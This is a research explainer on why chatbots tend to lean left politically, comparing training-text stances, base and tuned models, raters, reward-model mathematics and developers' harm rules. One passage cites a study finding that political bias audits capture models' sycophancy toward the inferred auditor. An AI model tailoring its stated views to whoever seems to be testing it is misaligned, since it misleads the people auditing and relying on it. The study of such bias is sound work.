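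### Do models take the same positions as their text?

A collection can lean left without passing the lean on to a model, so Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the text with the models' answers. They used GPT-5.4 mini to mark whether each political document supported or opposed policies in eight areas. They then scored each area with the same stance formula they had used for questionnaire answers, but counted documents instead. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a score of +0.59. On free-market economics, 397 were in favour and 1,153 against, a score of −0.49.

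The models then answered the 239 statements from European voting advice applications that Ceron had used in 2024. They generally supported a larger welfare state, environmental protection, international cooperation and liberal social policies. They generally opposed free-market economics, spending restraint and limits on migration, and they had no clear position on law and order. (The older models in the 2024 study had moderately favoured free markets and spending restraint.)

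The team measured the match with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven comparisons. It ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 for Olmo 3, and was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia.

Five of the seven comparisons involve Olmo 3 at different stages of training, so they are not independent. Each comparison also uses only eight pairs of numbers. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2's correlation runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so its correlation isn't statistically significant.

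A high correlation is also easier to get here than it seems. The left-wing position is to support the policy in four of the areas and to oppose it in the other four. Any two sets of scores that lean left will therefore tend to be positive in the first four areas and negative in the rest. The invented figures below show how much this matters.

| Policy area | Text | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger welfare state | +0.6 | +0.3 |
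| Environmental protection | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| International cooperation | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Liberal society | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Free-market economics | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Limits on migration | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Spending restraint | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Law and order | −0.1 | −0.7 |

Within each group of four, the model's positions are in exactly the reverse order of the text's, strongest where the text's are weakest, yet the correlation is still 0.72. Most of the real correlations are higher, and both the text and the models take their weakest positions on law and order, so the two probably match in more than direction. But much of the 0.88 may only reflect that both lean left.

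Another difficulty is that the four pretraining and midtraining collections contain similar positions, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs. This helps the explanation because similar text could produce similar models even when no documents overlap. But it also means that Falcon 2 would match Pythia's text almost as well as its own. To show that models follow their text, researchers need models trained on collections with different positions.

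The comparison between base models and chatbots has a similar weakness. Olmo 3's base model took the same positions as the finished chatbot, only less firmly, and Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already established the match. But that base model had seen instruction-style examples in midtraining. Pythia is a cleaner test because it learned from the Pile alone, and it had the weakest match. It had no significant position in four of the eight areas and slightly favoured limits on migration. Many of its answers were unusable, though, so its results don't support the explanation but are only weak evidence against it.

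### The slant in the post-training text

Olmo 3's post-training text was more lopsided than its pretraining text. The fine-tuning examples expressed a significantly stronger position than the pretraining and midtraining collections in five of the eight areas, including welfare, the environment and migration, and the preference data did so in three. Post-training uses far less text, with about 3 gigabytes of fine-tuning examples compared with 4 terabytes for Dolma 3, but it comes later and teaches the model how to answer, so each example could have a much larger effect.

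Some of this text may not be political argument. Common topics in the fine-tuning examples included stereotypes, discrimination and respectful language, and these examples could include demonstrations of how to respond to an offensive request. A count of documents is also an uncertain guide to the effect of preference data, because the effect depends on whether the left-leaning text is in the preferred answer or the rejected one.

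The correlation with the training text rose from 0.91 for the base model, using Dolmino 3, to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. The text at every stage pointed in the same direction in all eight areas, so a chatbot that learned its positions entirely from pretraining would look much the same in these data as one that learned them largely from fine-tuning. The small rise is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed little.

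### Opinions on Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) used more questions to make a more detailed comparison. They came from 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For each case, researchers had already surveyed at least 1,500 Americans, who chose between two positions. One question was whether states could ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic.

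The team gave eight chatbots the same choices, 30 times per case. It also searched five public training collections for documents about each case, using keywords and the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B then rated how far each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with a person's, so they were usable but imprecise.

Two versions of an early Olmo chatbot provide the best evidence, because they were the only models known to have learned from exactly one of the collections, Dolma. Their answers correlated with the positions in Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57. Neither version's answers correlated significantly with the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans, so the match with the text can't just reflect a shared preference for the Democratic side. The match also doesn't explain a left lean, since the models didn't clearly follow Democrats on these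 cases.

Llama 3 70B was closer to the usual finding. Its answers correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public collection similar to its training text, and at 0.48 with Democrats' opinions. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which of the two the model resembled more.

GPT-4o and Google's Gemma also matched several of the collections, although their developers haven't disclosed what they trained on. Xu and colleagues suggest that the undisclosed text may be similar. Models and documents may also tend to favour the same side for a common reason, such as one legal argument being more widely accepted than the other. A correlation can't show which explanation is correct.

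The team also looked for a match with Olmo's post-training text and found none. But only 15 of the 32 cases had relevant documents in the fine-tuning examples, and only 10 had any in the preference data, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of post-training.

### Which parties' words can a model predict?

Lerner and Yvon avoided questionnaires altogether. They gave models the words of real politicians and measured how well the models predicted them, which works for base models as well as chatbots. The standard measure is perplexity:

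PPL = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to the whole text and L is the number of tokens in it. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. If a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Models divide text into tokens differently, which makes their perplexities hard to compare. For party manifestos, Lerner and Yvon therefore used a related measure, the average number of bits needed to encode each character. They also matched the lengths of the parties' texts, because longer passages are easier to predict. They ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages, giving 4 points to the family whose text was easiest to predict and 0 to the hardest. A model that favoured no family would give each an average of 2.0. The table shows the range of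 scores across five base models and the tuned version of each.

| Party family | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Social democrats | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Conservatives | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Socialists and other left parties | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Liberals | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Nationalists and radical right | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The models were best at predicting mainstream parties, with some advantage for the moderate left. The social democrats came first and the nationalists a distant last, which could look like a left lean, but the conservatives came second, ahead of the parties to the left of the social democrats, whose score was close to 2.0.

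Perplexity also does not rise or fall steadily from left to right in European Parliament speeches from 2009 to 2011. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, it was 19.7 for the radical left, 21.0 for the Greens, 17.7 for the social democrats, 17.8 for the main centre-right group and 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group further to the right.

The Greens' result shows that predicting a text well is different from agreeing with it. In the German voting tests, the Greens were among the parties chatbots agreed with most often, yet here their speeches were among the hardest to predict. A model trained on hundreds of a politician's speeches may predict the next one easily and still argue against it when asked. Perplexity also depends on vocabulary, style and how often similar text appears in the training data, none of which requires political agreement.

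Lerner and Yvon found that tuning a model into a chatbot hardly changed which groups it predicted best. Across the eight groups in the European Parliament, the perplexities of the base and tuned models correlated at 0.99, or 0.97 for Gemma. They conclude that differences in how well models handle parties' text come from pretraining, which is reasonable as a conclusion about prediction. The chatbots also usually translated a group's speeches worse when those speeches were harder to predict.

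The 0.99 figure is much weaker evidence about the lean in chatbots' answers, because a chatbot could learn to give different opinions in post-training without becoming any worse at predicting parliamentary speeches. The figure does not show whether post-training increases the lean, reduces it or has no effect on it.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

These studies mostly lack a comparison in which only the political balance of the ordinary training mixture changes. Ceron and colleagues leave that to future work. A developer could run it by pretraining copies of the same model from scratch. One would train on the usual mixture, which has about 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, another on equal numbers of each, and a third on a mixture with the ratio reversed.

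The replacement documents would need to match the originals in topic, length and type of website. Otherwise, a model trained on fewer left-leaning documents might also learn less about renewable energy or housing, and its answers could change for that reason. Since political documents make up only about 5% of the mixture, the developer could leave the rest unchanged. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

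Each base model would then get the same post-training. If the political documents cause the lean, the finished chatbots should differ, with the usual mixture producing the most left-leaning one. If post-training causes it, they should all have about the same lean. Repeating the experiment with post-training examples of different political balance would show how much each stage contributes. The tests should include writing tasks as well as questionnaires.

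Even a clear failure to change the lean would not entirely rule out the text as a cause. The documents that the classifier called neutral make up about 95% of the mixture, and they could also lean to one side, for example by presenting that side's assumptions as if everyone shared them. Developers would have to vary whole types of source, such as news sites, encyclopedias and books, to test that.

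The main obstacle is cost, because the experiment needs many full pretraining runs. Small models would be cheaper, but their answers to political questions are often too inconsistent to measure. As a compromise, the developer could start every copy from the same partly trained model and vary only the political documents in midtraining, which uses far less text than pretraining. However, the political text would again come late in training, when it may have more influence than usual.

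## Does the lean come from the people who rate answers, or from the training built on their ratings?

People often blame the lean on raters, the workers who compare a chatbot's answers during preference training. This explanation combines the claim that raters hold left-of-centre views and pass them on through their choices with the claim that post-training creates or strengthens a lean whoever the raters are, for example by turning a slight tendency into a firm one. Hiring a politically balanced group of raters could remove the lean if their politics cause it, but would change little if the training would produce a lean with any raters.

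Several teams have looked for an effect of post-training by comparing a model before and after it. To trace any effect to the raters, they would also need to know the raters' politics, which is much harder to find out.

### Comparing models before and after tuning

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made an early comparison with OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, some with pretraining only and some tuned with human feedback. Instead of asking for a written answer, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option. They then compared this spread with the spread of answers in 60 groups of Americans. For each question, the similarity is

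1 − distance / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options. The distance is the average number of steps along the list of options that the model's probability would have to move to match the group's answers. Suppose there are four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group chooses the first. A model that always chose the second would score 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and one that always chose the last would score 0. The table gives averages over all the questions.

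| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Liberals minus conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 (tuned) | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 | +0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | +0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | +0.038 |
| ada (OpenAI, base) | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 | −0.012 |
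| text-ada-001 (tuned) | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.696 | −0.011 |
| j1-grande (AI21, base) | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | +0.008 |

The base version of davinci was equally close to liberals and conservatives, while text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals. But text-davinci-003 was less similar than davinci to every group, including liberals (0.721, down from 0.774), and the drop was largest for conservatives.

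The probable reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while people in any real group disagree. When Santurkar and colleagues instead compared its answers with each group's most common answer, it matched liberals and moderates well. It gave more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, which they call close to a caricature of liberal opinion. It was still closer to conservatives on religion, though.

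Tuning affected models differently. It left the balance between liberals and conservatives almost unchanged in ada, a much smaller model. Santurkar and colleagues describe AI21's tuned model as similar to the base models. It remained closest to moderates, though it moved from slightly nearer conservatives to slightly nearer liberals. AI21 published few details, so they warn that the "base" j1-grande may already have had some tuning. These differences suggest that the shift depends on the data and methods used in tuning.

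All these models are obsolete, but later comparisons mostly agree. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) found that base models looked politically neutral on orientation tests that placed most chatbots left of centre. Faulborn and colleagues also found that base models scored close to zero on their scale and that the tuned versions scored significantly further left.

Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models, using questions from the 2022 and 2024 rounds of the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. They tested the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In both years, all three tuned models came out near people who call themselves strong Democrats. The base models came out near people who identify with neither party, except for Llama on the 2022 questions, which fell between weak and strong Democrats. The researchers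 conclude that tuning, not pretraining, produces the partisan pattern.

### Is a base model near the centre really neutral?

That conclusion requires the base models' answers to be meaningful, but Labat and colleagues found such answers too erratic for a survey to work. Random answers produce a score near the middle of most scales, so a base model can score zero without holding neutral views.

Rozado cautions that the base models he tested often gave incoherent or contradictory replies. He concludes that the lean could still come from pretraining and become visible only once fine-tuning has taught the model to answer, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral.

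As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose 80% of a base model's replies are unusable, 11% are left-wing and 9% are right-wing. If a researcher counts the unusable replies as neutral, the left leads by only two points. If fine-tuning then makes every reply usable without favouring either side, the left's lead grows to ten points (55% to 45%), although the balance among usable replies has not changed.

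Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether the order of the options affected the answers by reversing it. They excluded Mistral Nemo because its base version's answers followed the order. The other three base models gave the same most likely answer in both orders more than 85% of the time, so their answers weren't arbitrary. But this check can't show whether the answers would stay the same if the wording changed.

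There is also some direct evidence that base models lean. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which used Pew questions on politics and religion, reports that its base model "does not start neutral". *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) scored the sentiment of what models wrote about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, rather than using multiple-choice questions. It compared three base models (Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen 1.5 72B) with their tuned versions. The table shows how much more positive the answers were about Biden than about Trump.

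| Type of question | Base models | Tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| About good aspects of the candidate's policies | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| About bad aspects of the candidate's policies | 0.012 | 0.117 |

The base models already favoured Biden, and tuning increased the gap on all three types of question. The base models' gap was 69% as large as the tuned models' gap on neutral questions but only 10% as large on questions about bad aspects, so the share that tuning added varied with the type of question. A warmer tone towards one candidate also differs from a left-wing position on policy.

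Ceron and colleagues found a similar pattern in Olmo 3, whose base model took the same positions as the chatbot but less firmly. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that post-training strengthens the lean that models express, but much weaker evidence that models have no lean before post-training.

### Who the raters were

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-documented early example. According to Santurkar and colleagues, its raters were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. The answers from OpenAI's tuned models resembled those of liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans, but were a poor match for those of people over 65. Santurkar and colleagues note the overlap with the raters but don't conclude that the raters caused this pattern, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial systems.

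Their description of the raters covers age, ethnicity and education, but not party or ideology. Those characteristics don't reliably indicate a person's politics, since many young graduates are conservative. The poor match with older Americans doesn't settle the question either, because the base models also matched them badly.

The raters may also have had less freedom than the explanation assumes. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, examines how developers chose and instructed raters, and distinguishes three roles:

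- Raters can extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider.
- They can supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is false or whether the public would find it offensive.
- They can have authority to decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public.

Coyne places InstructGPT in the first group. OpenAI's researchers compared applicants' judgements with their own and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They also graded applicants' replies to sensitive prompts, and later answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". If the researchers leaned left on sensitive subjects, this screening could introduce a lean even when the applicants were politically balanced.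 The raters' party would then explain little of the lean, because the researchers had chosen raters who agreed with them.

In 2022, Anthropic chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, didn't filter them by agreement, and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. This left more room for the raters' own politics to influence their ratings than Google DeepMind's method, which asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as a ban on threatening statements.

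For Coyne, raters have political authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and none of these procedures met that condition. He also criticises OpenAI's vague instructions, which told raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whether to apply company policy, their own judgement or the community's standards. A reward model trained on such ratings learns a mixture of all three.

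### Do ratings express political preferences?

Even if a developer recorded every rater's party, it couldn't assume that each choice expressed the rater's politics. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies decades of research on opinion surveys to this question. People often answer survey questions without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In a classic 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues were poor predictors of their later answers.

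Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two public datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistencies had not simply cancelled out as random noise would. They didn't measure whether the inconsistency leaned left or right, so the result doesn't show that unreliable raters push models to the left. It does show that a reward model can learn a systematic preference that doesn't correspond to anyone's settled views.

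They expect the problem to be worst for contested subjects, including political neutrality, and smaller when one answer is clearly better. A rater comparing two essays on immigration may choose the more polished one. If the more polished essays happened to lean left, the reward model could learn to favour left-wing essays even if the raters had no political preference.

In a direct test, researchers would show left-wing and right-wing raters the same pairs of political answers and record which answers they chose. They would then train one reward model on each group's choices and a third on a balanced mixture, and use each to tune a copy of the same chatbot. If the raters' politics were the main cause, the three chatbots should differ clearly, and the balanced one should lean much less than an ordinary chatbot. If all three leaned left to a similar degree, the cause would have to be something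 other than the raters' politics. The demographic comparison for InstructGPT is much weaker evidence because it includes neither the raters' politics nor their choices on political prompts.

Human raters are also becoming a smaller part of the process. Coyne describes using language models to rank answers as a major trend and reports that it performs about as well as human rating on benchmarks. A model that judges whether an answer is harmful draws on its pretraining and any instructions from the developer. If people rated that model's own answers earlier, their preferences could carry over to the chatbot it helps train, but so could anything else the model has learned.

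Rozado also considers the possibility that many developers trained their chatbots on text written by ChatGPT and so copied its lean. The choices of a few OpenAI raters and researchers would then affect much of the industry. He doubts that this explains everything, because every company whose model he tested would have had to use such text, and enough of it to determine its model's politics.

### How a starting lean and a reward combine

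The mathematics of preference training shows why it is hard to divide responsibility between a model's starting lean and the ratings. The training rewards the model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving its probabilities away from those of the starting model, which has usually been through supervised fine-tuning. In the ideal case, the result is

tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

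where "∝" means "proportional to", so the tuned probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The number β determines how much the reward counts. A large β means a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model. Actual training only approximates this result, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, explain.

Suppose a model can give either a left-wing or a right-wing answer, and starts by giving the left-wing one 55% of the time. The odds of a left-wing answer are 55/45, or 1.22. If the left-wing answer's reward is higher and the difference multiplied by β is 1, training multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. The new odds are 3.32, so 77% of answers are left-wing. The table gives the results for other starting points and reward gaps, where a negative gap favours the right.

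| Starting split, left to right | β × reward gap | Left-wing answers after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55 to 45 | 0 | 55% |
| 55 to 45 | 1 | 77% |
| 55 to 45 | 2 | 90% |
| 50 to 50 | 1 | 73% |
| 55 to 45 | −1 | 31% |

In this example, the reward matters much more than the starting lean. A reward gap of 1 takes a balanced model to 73%, and the starting lean adds only four points. A gap of 0.2 in favour of the right would cancel the starting lean.

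A large effect doesn't require strongly partisan raters, however. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If β is 10, a reward difference of 0.1 gives a scaled gap of 1. By this formula, raters would prefer the left-wing answer 52.5% of the time, but the chatbot would give it 77% of the time. Such a slight preference would be hard to notice in a sample of ratings, and it might reflect style as easily as politics.

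Post-training can also enlarge a lean that the raters don't share. Suppose raters ignore politics and tend to prefer whichever answer sounds more familiar, so that the reward rises with the logarithm of the starting probability. In the formula, this raises every starting probability to some power. With a power of 10, the odds of a left-wing answer rise from 1.22 to about 7.4, so 88% of the answers are left-wing. A process like this would produce near-certain answers like those Santurkar and colleagues found in text-davinci-003, but so would a strong political reward.

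### Reward models bring values of their own

Christian and colleagues found that the reward is not a faithful record of the raters' preferences, contrary to the formula's assumption. Developers build reward models from language models already trained on a great deal of text, and that earlier training also affects the rewards. The researchers had ten leading reward models, built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same preference data to build a reward model on each family. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

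The same difference appeared across 54 versions of the question and with a psychological word list. Llama-based reward models gave higher ranks to words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and Gemma-based ones gave higher ranks to words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities of the underlying models, including versions that had only been pretrained.

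They then trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same settings and ratings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of the training, and then stopped narrowing. With about 100,000 or more preference pairs, the gap became small, but reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Another team's reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's method preserved more of the original model.

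Love and freedom appeal to both left and right, so these results don't concern party politics. On another word list, Llama's reward models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma's favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Psychologists usually associate care and fairness with liberals, and authority, loyalty and sanctity with conservatives, so each model family favoured some words from both sides. The method also relies mainly on one-word answers, and the team's own training runs used models of only two or three billion parameters.

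Still, the experiment weakens any simple claim that the lean comes from the raters. Two developers could buy the same ratings from the same people and end up with reward models that favour different values. Pretraining text can influence a chatbot twice, first through the starting model and again through the reward model. Christian and colleagues note that earlier researchers found political bias in reward models but didn't establish its source, and pretraining is now a plausible candidate.

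### Preferences between countries

The strongest recent claim for post-training comes from Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They measured whether models favour particular countries in disputes. In one of their 79 scenarios, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. They asked models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles. A model that really favours one country should name the other when the question is reversed, so they based their main results on the 31 scenarios where models usually did this.

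They tested the base and chat versions of seven models with seven to nine billion parameters each. Their score is the logarithm of the odds that a model sides with China, so 0 is neutral. Six of the seven base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15, close to neutral or slightly against China. They set aside the seventh, GLM 4, because its base version behaved as if it had already been tuned somewhat. The base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, and Alibaba's chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

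Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Yi, from 01.AI, was the exception. A pattern that holds for six of seven models could easily be chance (p = 0.125). Qwen was the only chat model that clearly favoured China, and its score fell to +0.84 when the team let it reason for a sentence or two before choosing.

Bladon and Bent's title goes further than their evidence. They tested no raters, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and safety training. They also can't tell whether a developer intended the shift, or rule out that base models have preferences that multiple choice doesn't reveal, a problem the political surveys share. The base version of Mistral, for example, gave almost none of its probability to the two permitted answers. Qwen is the most convincing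 case because both of its versions nearly always used the permitted answers.

The result doesn't easily apply to the left lean, because national preferences mostly moved in opposite directions in Chinese and Western models, whereas both groups of chatbots usually lean left. If post-training causes the left lean, it must do so through something Chinese and Western developers share, such as similar example answers, similar ideas of a good reply or text from the same older chatbots.

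### Changing the lean on purpose

Developers can give a chatbot a political lean through post-training. Rozado built LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT to lean in opposite directions. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, researchers fine-tuned a model on the survey answers of a single group, such as very conservative Republicans. The model's default answers became one-sided, even on questions it hadn't seen in training, and it became worse at answering as other groups would. Further training in recognising different groups' views restored this ability, but the model's default answers stayed one-sided.

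A lean created in English can also spread to other languages. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, trained multilingual models on political views in English and tested them in several Western languages. The models' opinions hardly differed between languages before or after the training. A developer whose raters worked only in English could therefore affect the political answers that German or French users receive.

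These experiments show that post-training can move a lean, but not that it created the one in ordinary chatbots. In the formula, a scaled gap of 2 in favour of the right lowers a model's share of left-wing answers from 55% to 14%, and an equal gap in favour of the left raises it to 90%. Partisan training would work whatever had caused the original lean, so even removing a lean this way wouldn't show that post-training had caused it. Lerner and Yvon consider it trivial to fine-tune a model to give a chosen answer to a chosen question. Feng and colleagues moved models left and right with further pretraining, so both stages can change a lean. To find out which stage produced the lean in ordinary chatbots, researchers have to study or vary the data that developers normally use.

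Training data about sport can change a model's political answers, as film reviews did in Kamal and colleagues' study. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of a Qwen chatbot to name a favourite sports team. One copy learned from 99 examples of teams from the American South, the other from 98 examples of teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, matching the politics of those regions.

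Both copies changed in much the same way, and neither moved clearly left or right. They expressed more support than the original for gun rights, a conservative position, and for abortion, a liberal one. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, whereas the original almost always gave 9. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the model to express opinions at all, since the original usually responded that it had none. The training may also have made the model less coherent. When asked to explain a rating of 9 for abortion, the coastal copy once wrote "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

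Shifts as erratic as these would send some chatbots left and others right, so they can't explain why most chatbots lean the same way.

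## Do developers' rules about harm push answers to the left?

In post-training, developers also train chatbots to refuse requests that break their rules against hate speech, harassment and misinformation, or to soften the answers. Most large developers have broadly similar rules, which might explain why chatbots from rival companies lean the same way.

### How a rule could tilt answers without mentioning politics

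Suppose a developer forbids demeaning statements about immigrants. If more of the statements this rule catches come from the right, the model will reject more right-wing statements, and a political test will record a left lean even though the rule doesn't mention parties.

Thilo Hagendorff gives the fullest version of this argument in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. He argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, because policies against hate speech and exclusionary content are based on liberal assumptions about inclusion and equal treatment.

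The direct effect of such a rule is easy to calculate with Faulborn and colleagues' score, which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Take an invented model that, without any rules, agrees with half of the left-wing statements and half of the right-wing ones. A rule then makes it reject a share r of the right-wing statements and a share l of the left-wing ones. Its score becomes

(l − r) / 2

If the rule applies to 20% of the right-wing statements and 4% of the left-wing ones, the score is −0.08. For a score of −0.25, the gap between those two percentages would have to be 50 points. Few questionnaires contain that many statements about minorities or vaccines, and a rule against hate speech doesn't apply to statements about pensions or tariffs.

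The rules could explain a lean on economic questions only if they also had an indirect effect. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, the company says it believes that training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. A model trained to reject demeaning statements might therefore learn to write like the kind of person who rejects them, and pick up that person's views on taxation too. This is plausible but untested. Training models on film reviews and on sports teams changed their political answers, but in no consistent direction.

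### Care, fairness and the other foundations

Hagendorff's argument draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgements rest on several separate concerns. These include care (suffering), fairness (justice and rights), loyalty (duty to one's group), authority (leadership and tradition), and sanctity or purity (self-discipline and avoiding degradation). In 2009 the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that American liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives gave the five more equal weight.

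Training a model to avoid harm rewards answers that express care and fairness. Hagendorff adds that developers' guidelines don't require models to honour authority or tradition. A model trained this way could answer a moral foundations questionnaire much as a liberal would, even if nobody had trained it on political questions.

But conservatives value care and fairness too, so a model that ranks them first isn't necessarily liberal. Valuing care also leaves many policy disputes unsettled. Opponents of abortion cite harm to the unborn, and supporters of long prison sentences cite harm to victims. Hagendorff is also too quick to say that developers ignore conservative values. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints".

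Much of his evidence concerns people and governments, such as research that liberals are more open to new ideas and that left-wing governments tend to spend less on the military. He didn't test any models himself, so his argument doesn't justify the word "must".

### Seven models and four proposed causes

Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, took their title from Haidt's reply when they emailed him their early results. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4, DeepSeek R1, a Mistral model and Perplexity's Sonar Large in three ways:

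- They asked each model to rank the five foundations and say what percentage of its ethical reasoning rested on each.
- They gave it 12 scales from political science, including a ten-item Pew index and measures of authoritarianism and sexism.
- They wrote a new index of seven current American issues, such as gun control, in case the models had memorised the older scales.

All seven models ranked care first and fairness second. Four ranked purity third, and three ranked loyalty third. On the new index, the models nearly always preferred a liberal change to the current policy.

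On the 12 scales, the models scored on average 13% more liberal than their own estimates of a typical politically active American. GPT-4o scored 34% more liberal, and Gemini showed no measurable lean. Neuman and colleagues say that using the scales' midpoints as the baseline would give almost the same results. Gemini's result looks fragile, because in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), the same Gemini model tied with DeepSeek R1 as the furthest left of six models on the Political Compass, at −1.23 on a scale from −2 to +2.

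Neuman and colleagues propose four causes for the lean:

1. The training text comes disproportionately from urban, college-educated and Western writers.
2. Raters, following guidelines from Western organisations, rewarded inclusive and non-judgemental answers.
3. Academic ethics is dominated by theories with universal principles, which resemble care and fairness.
4. Developers tune models to avoid controversy, and appeals to care and fairness are the least likely to cause a backlash, whereas appeals to authority or purity are riskier.

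The fourth is close to the harm-rule explanation. The study can't tell it apart from the other three because the list draws heavily on the models' accounts of themselves. A model has no record of how its training changed it, and its training text probably includes articles about why chatbots lean left. The team acknowledges that such explanations are unreliable, but it still asked the models to estimate how they would have answered without fine-tuning. In those estimates, the average lean fell from 13% to 3%.

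The team also compared the base and tuned versions of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version was 11% more liberal, which Neuman and colleagues present as confirming the models' estimates. But Meta's own model had estimated that the base model would be slightly more liberal. The 11% average also depends on very few of the scales, as recalculating it without them shows.

| Scales included | Tuned version compared with base |
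| --- | --- |
| All 12 | 11% more liberal |
| Without the sexism scale | 3% more liberal |
| Without the sexism and authoritarianism scales | 1% more conservative |

The base model strongly agreed with every statement on the sexism scale, but a model that tends to agree with any statement could give the same answers. The base and tuned models both got the most liberal score possible on the Pew index. Even a large, general difference between them would not show that the harm rules were the cause, because tuning combines example answers, ratings and safety training.

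### Whom and what models refuse

Refusals show the effect of these rules more directly. In early 2023 David Rozado tested OpenAI's moderation system, a separate program that flags hateful text. It flagged the same derogatory sentences more often when they were about liberals than when they were about conservatives. That system is now out of date, and later tests have mostly compared demographic groups instead of parties.

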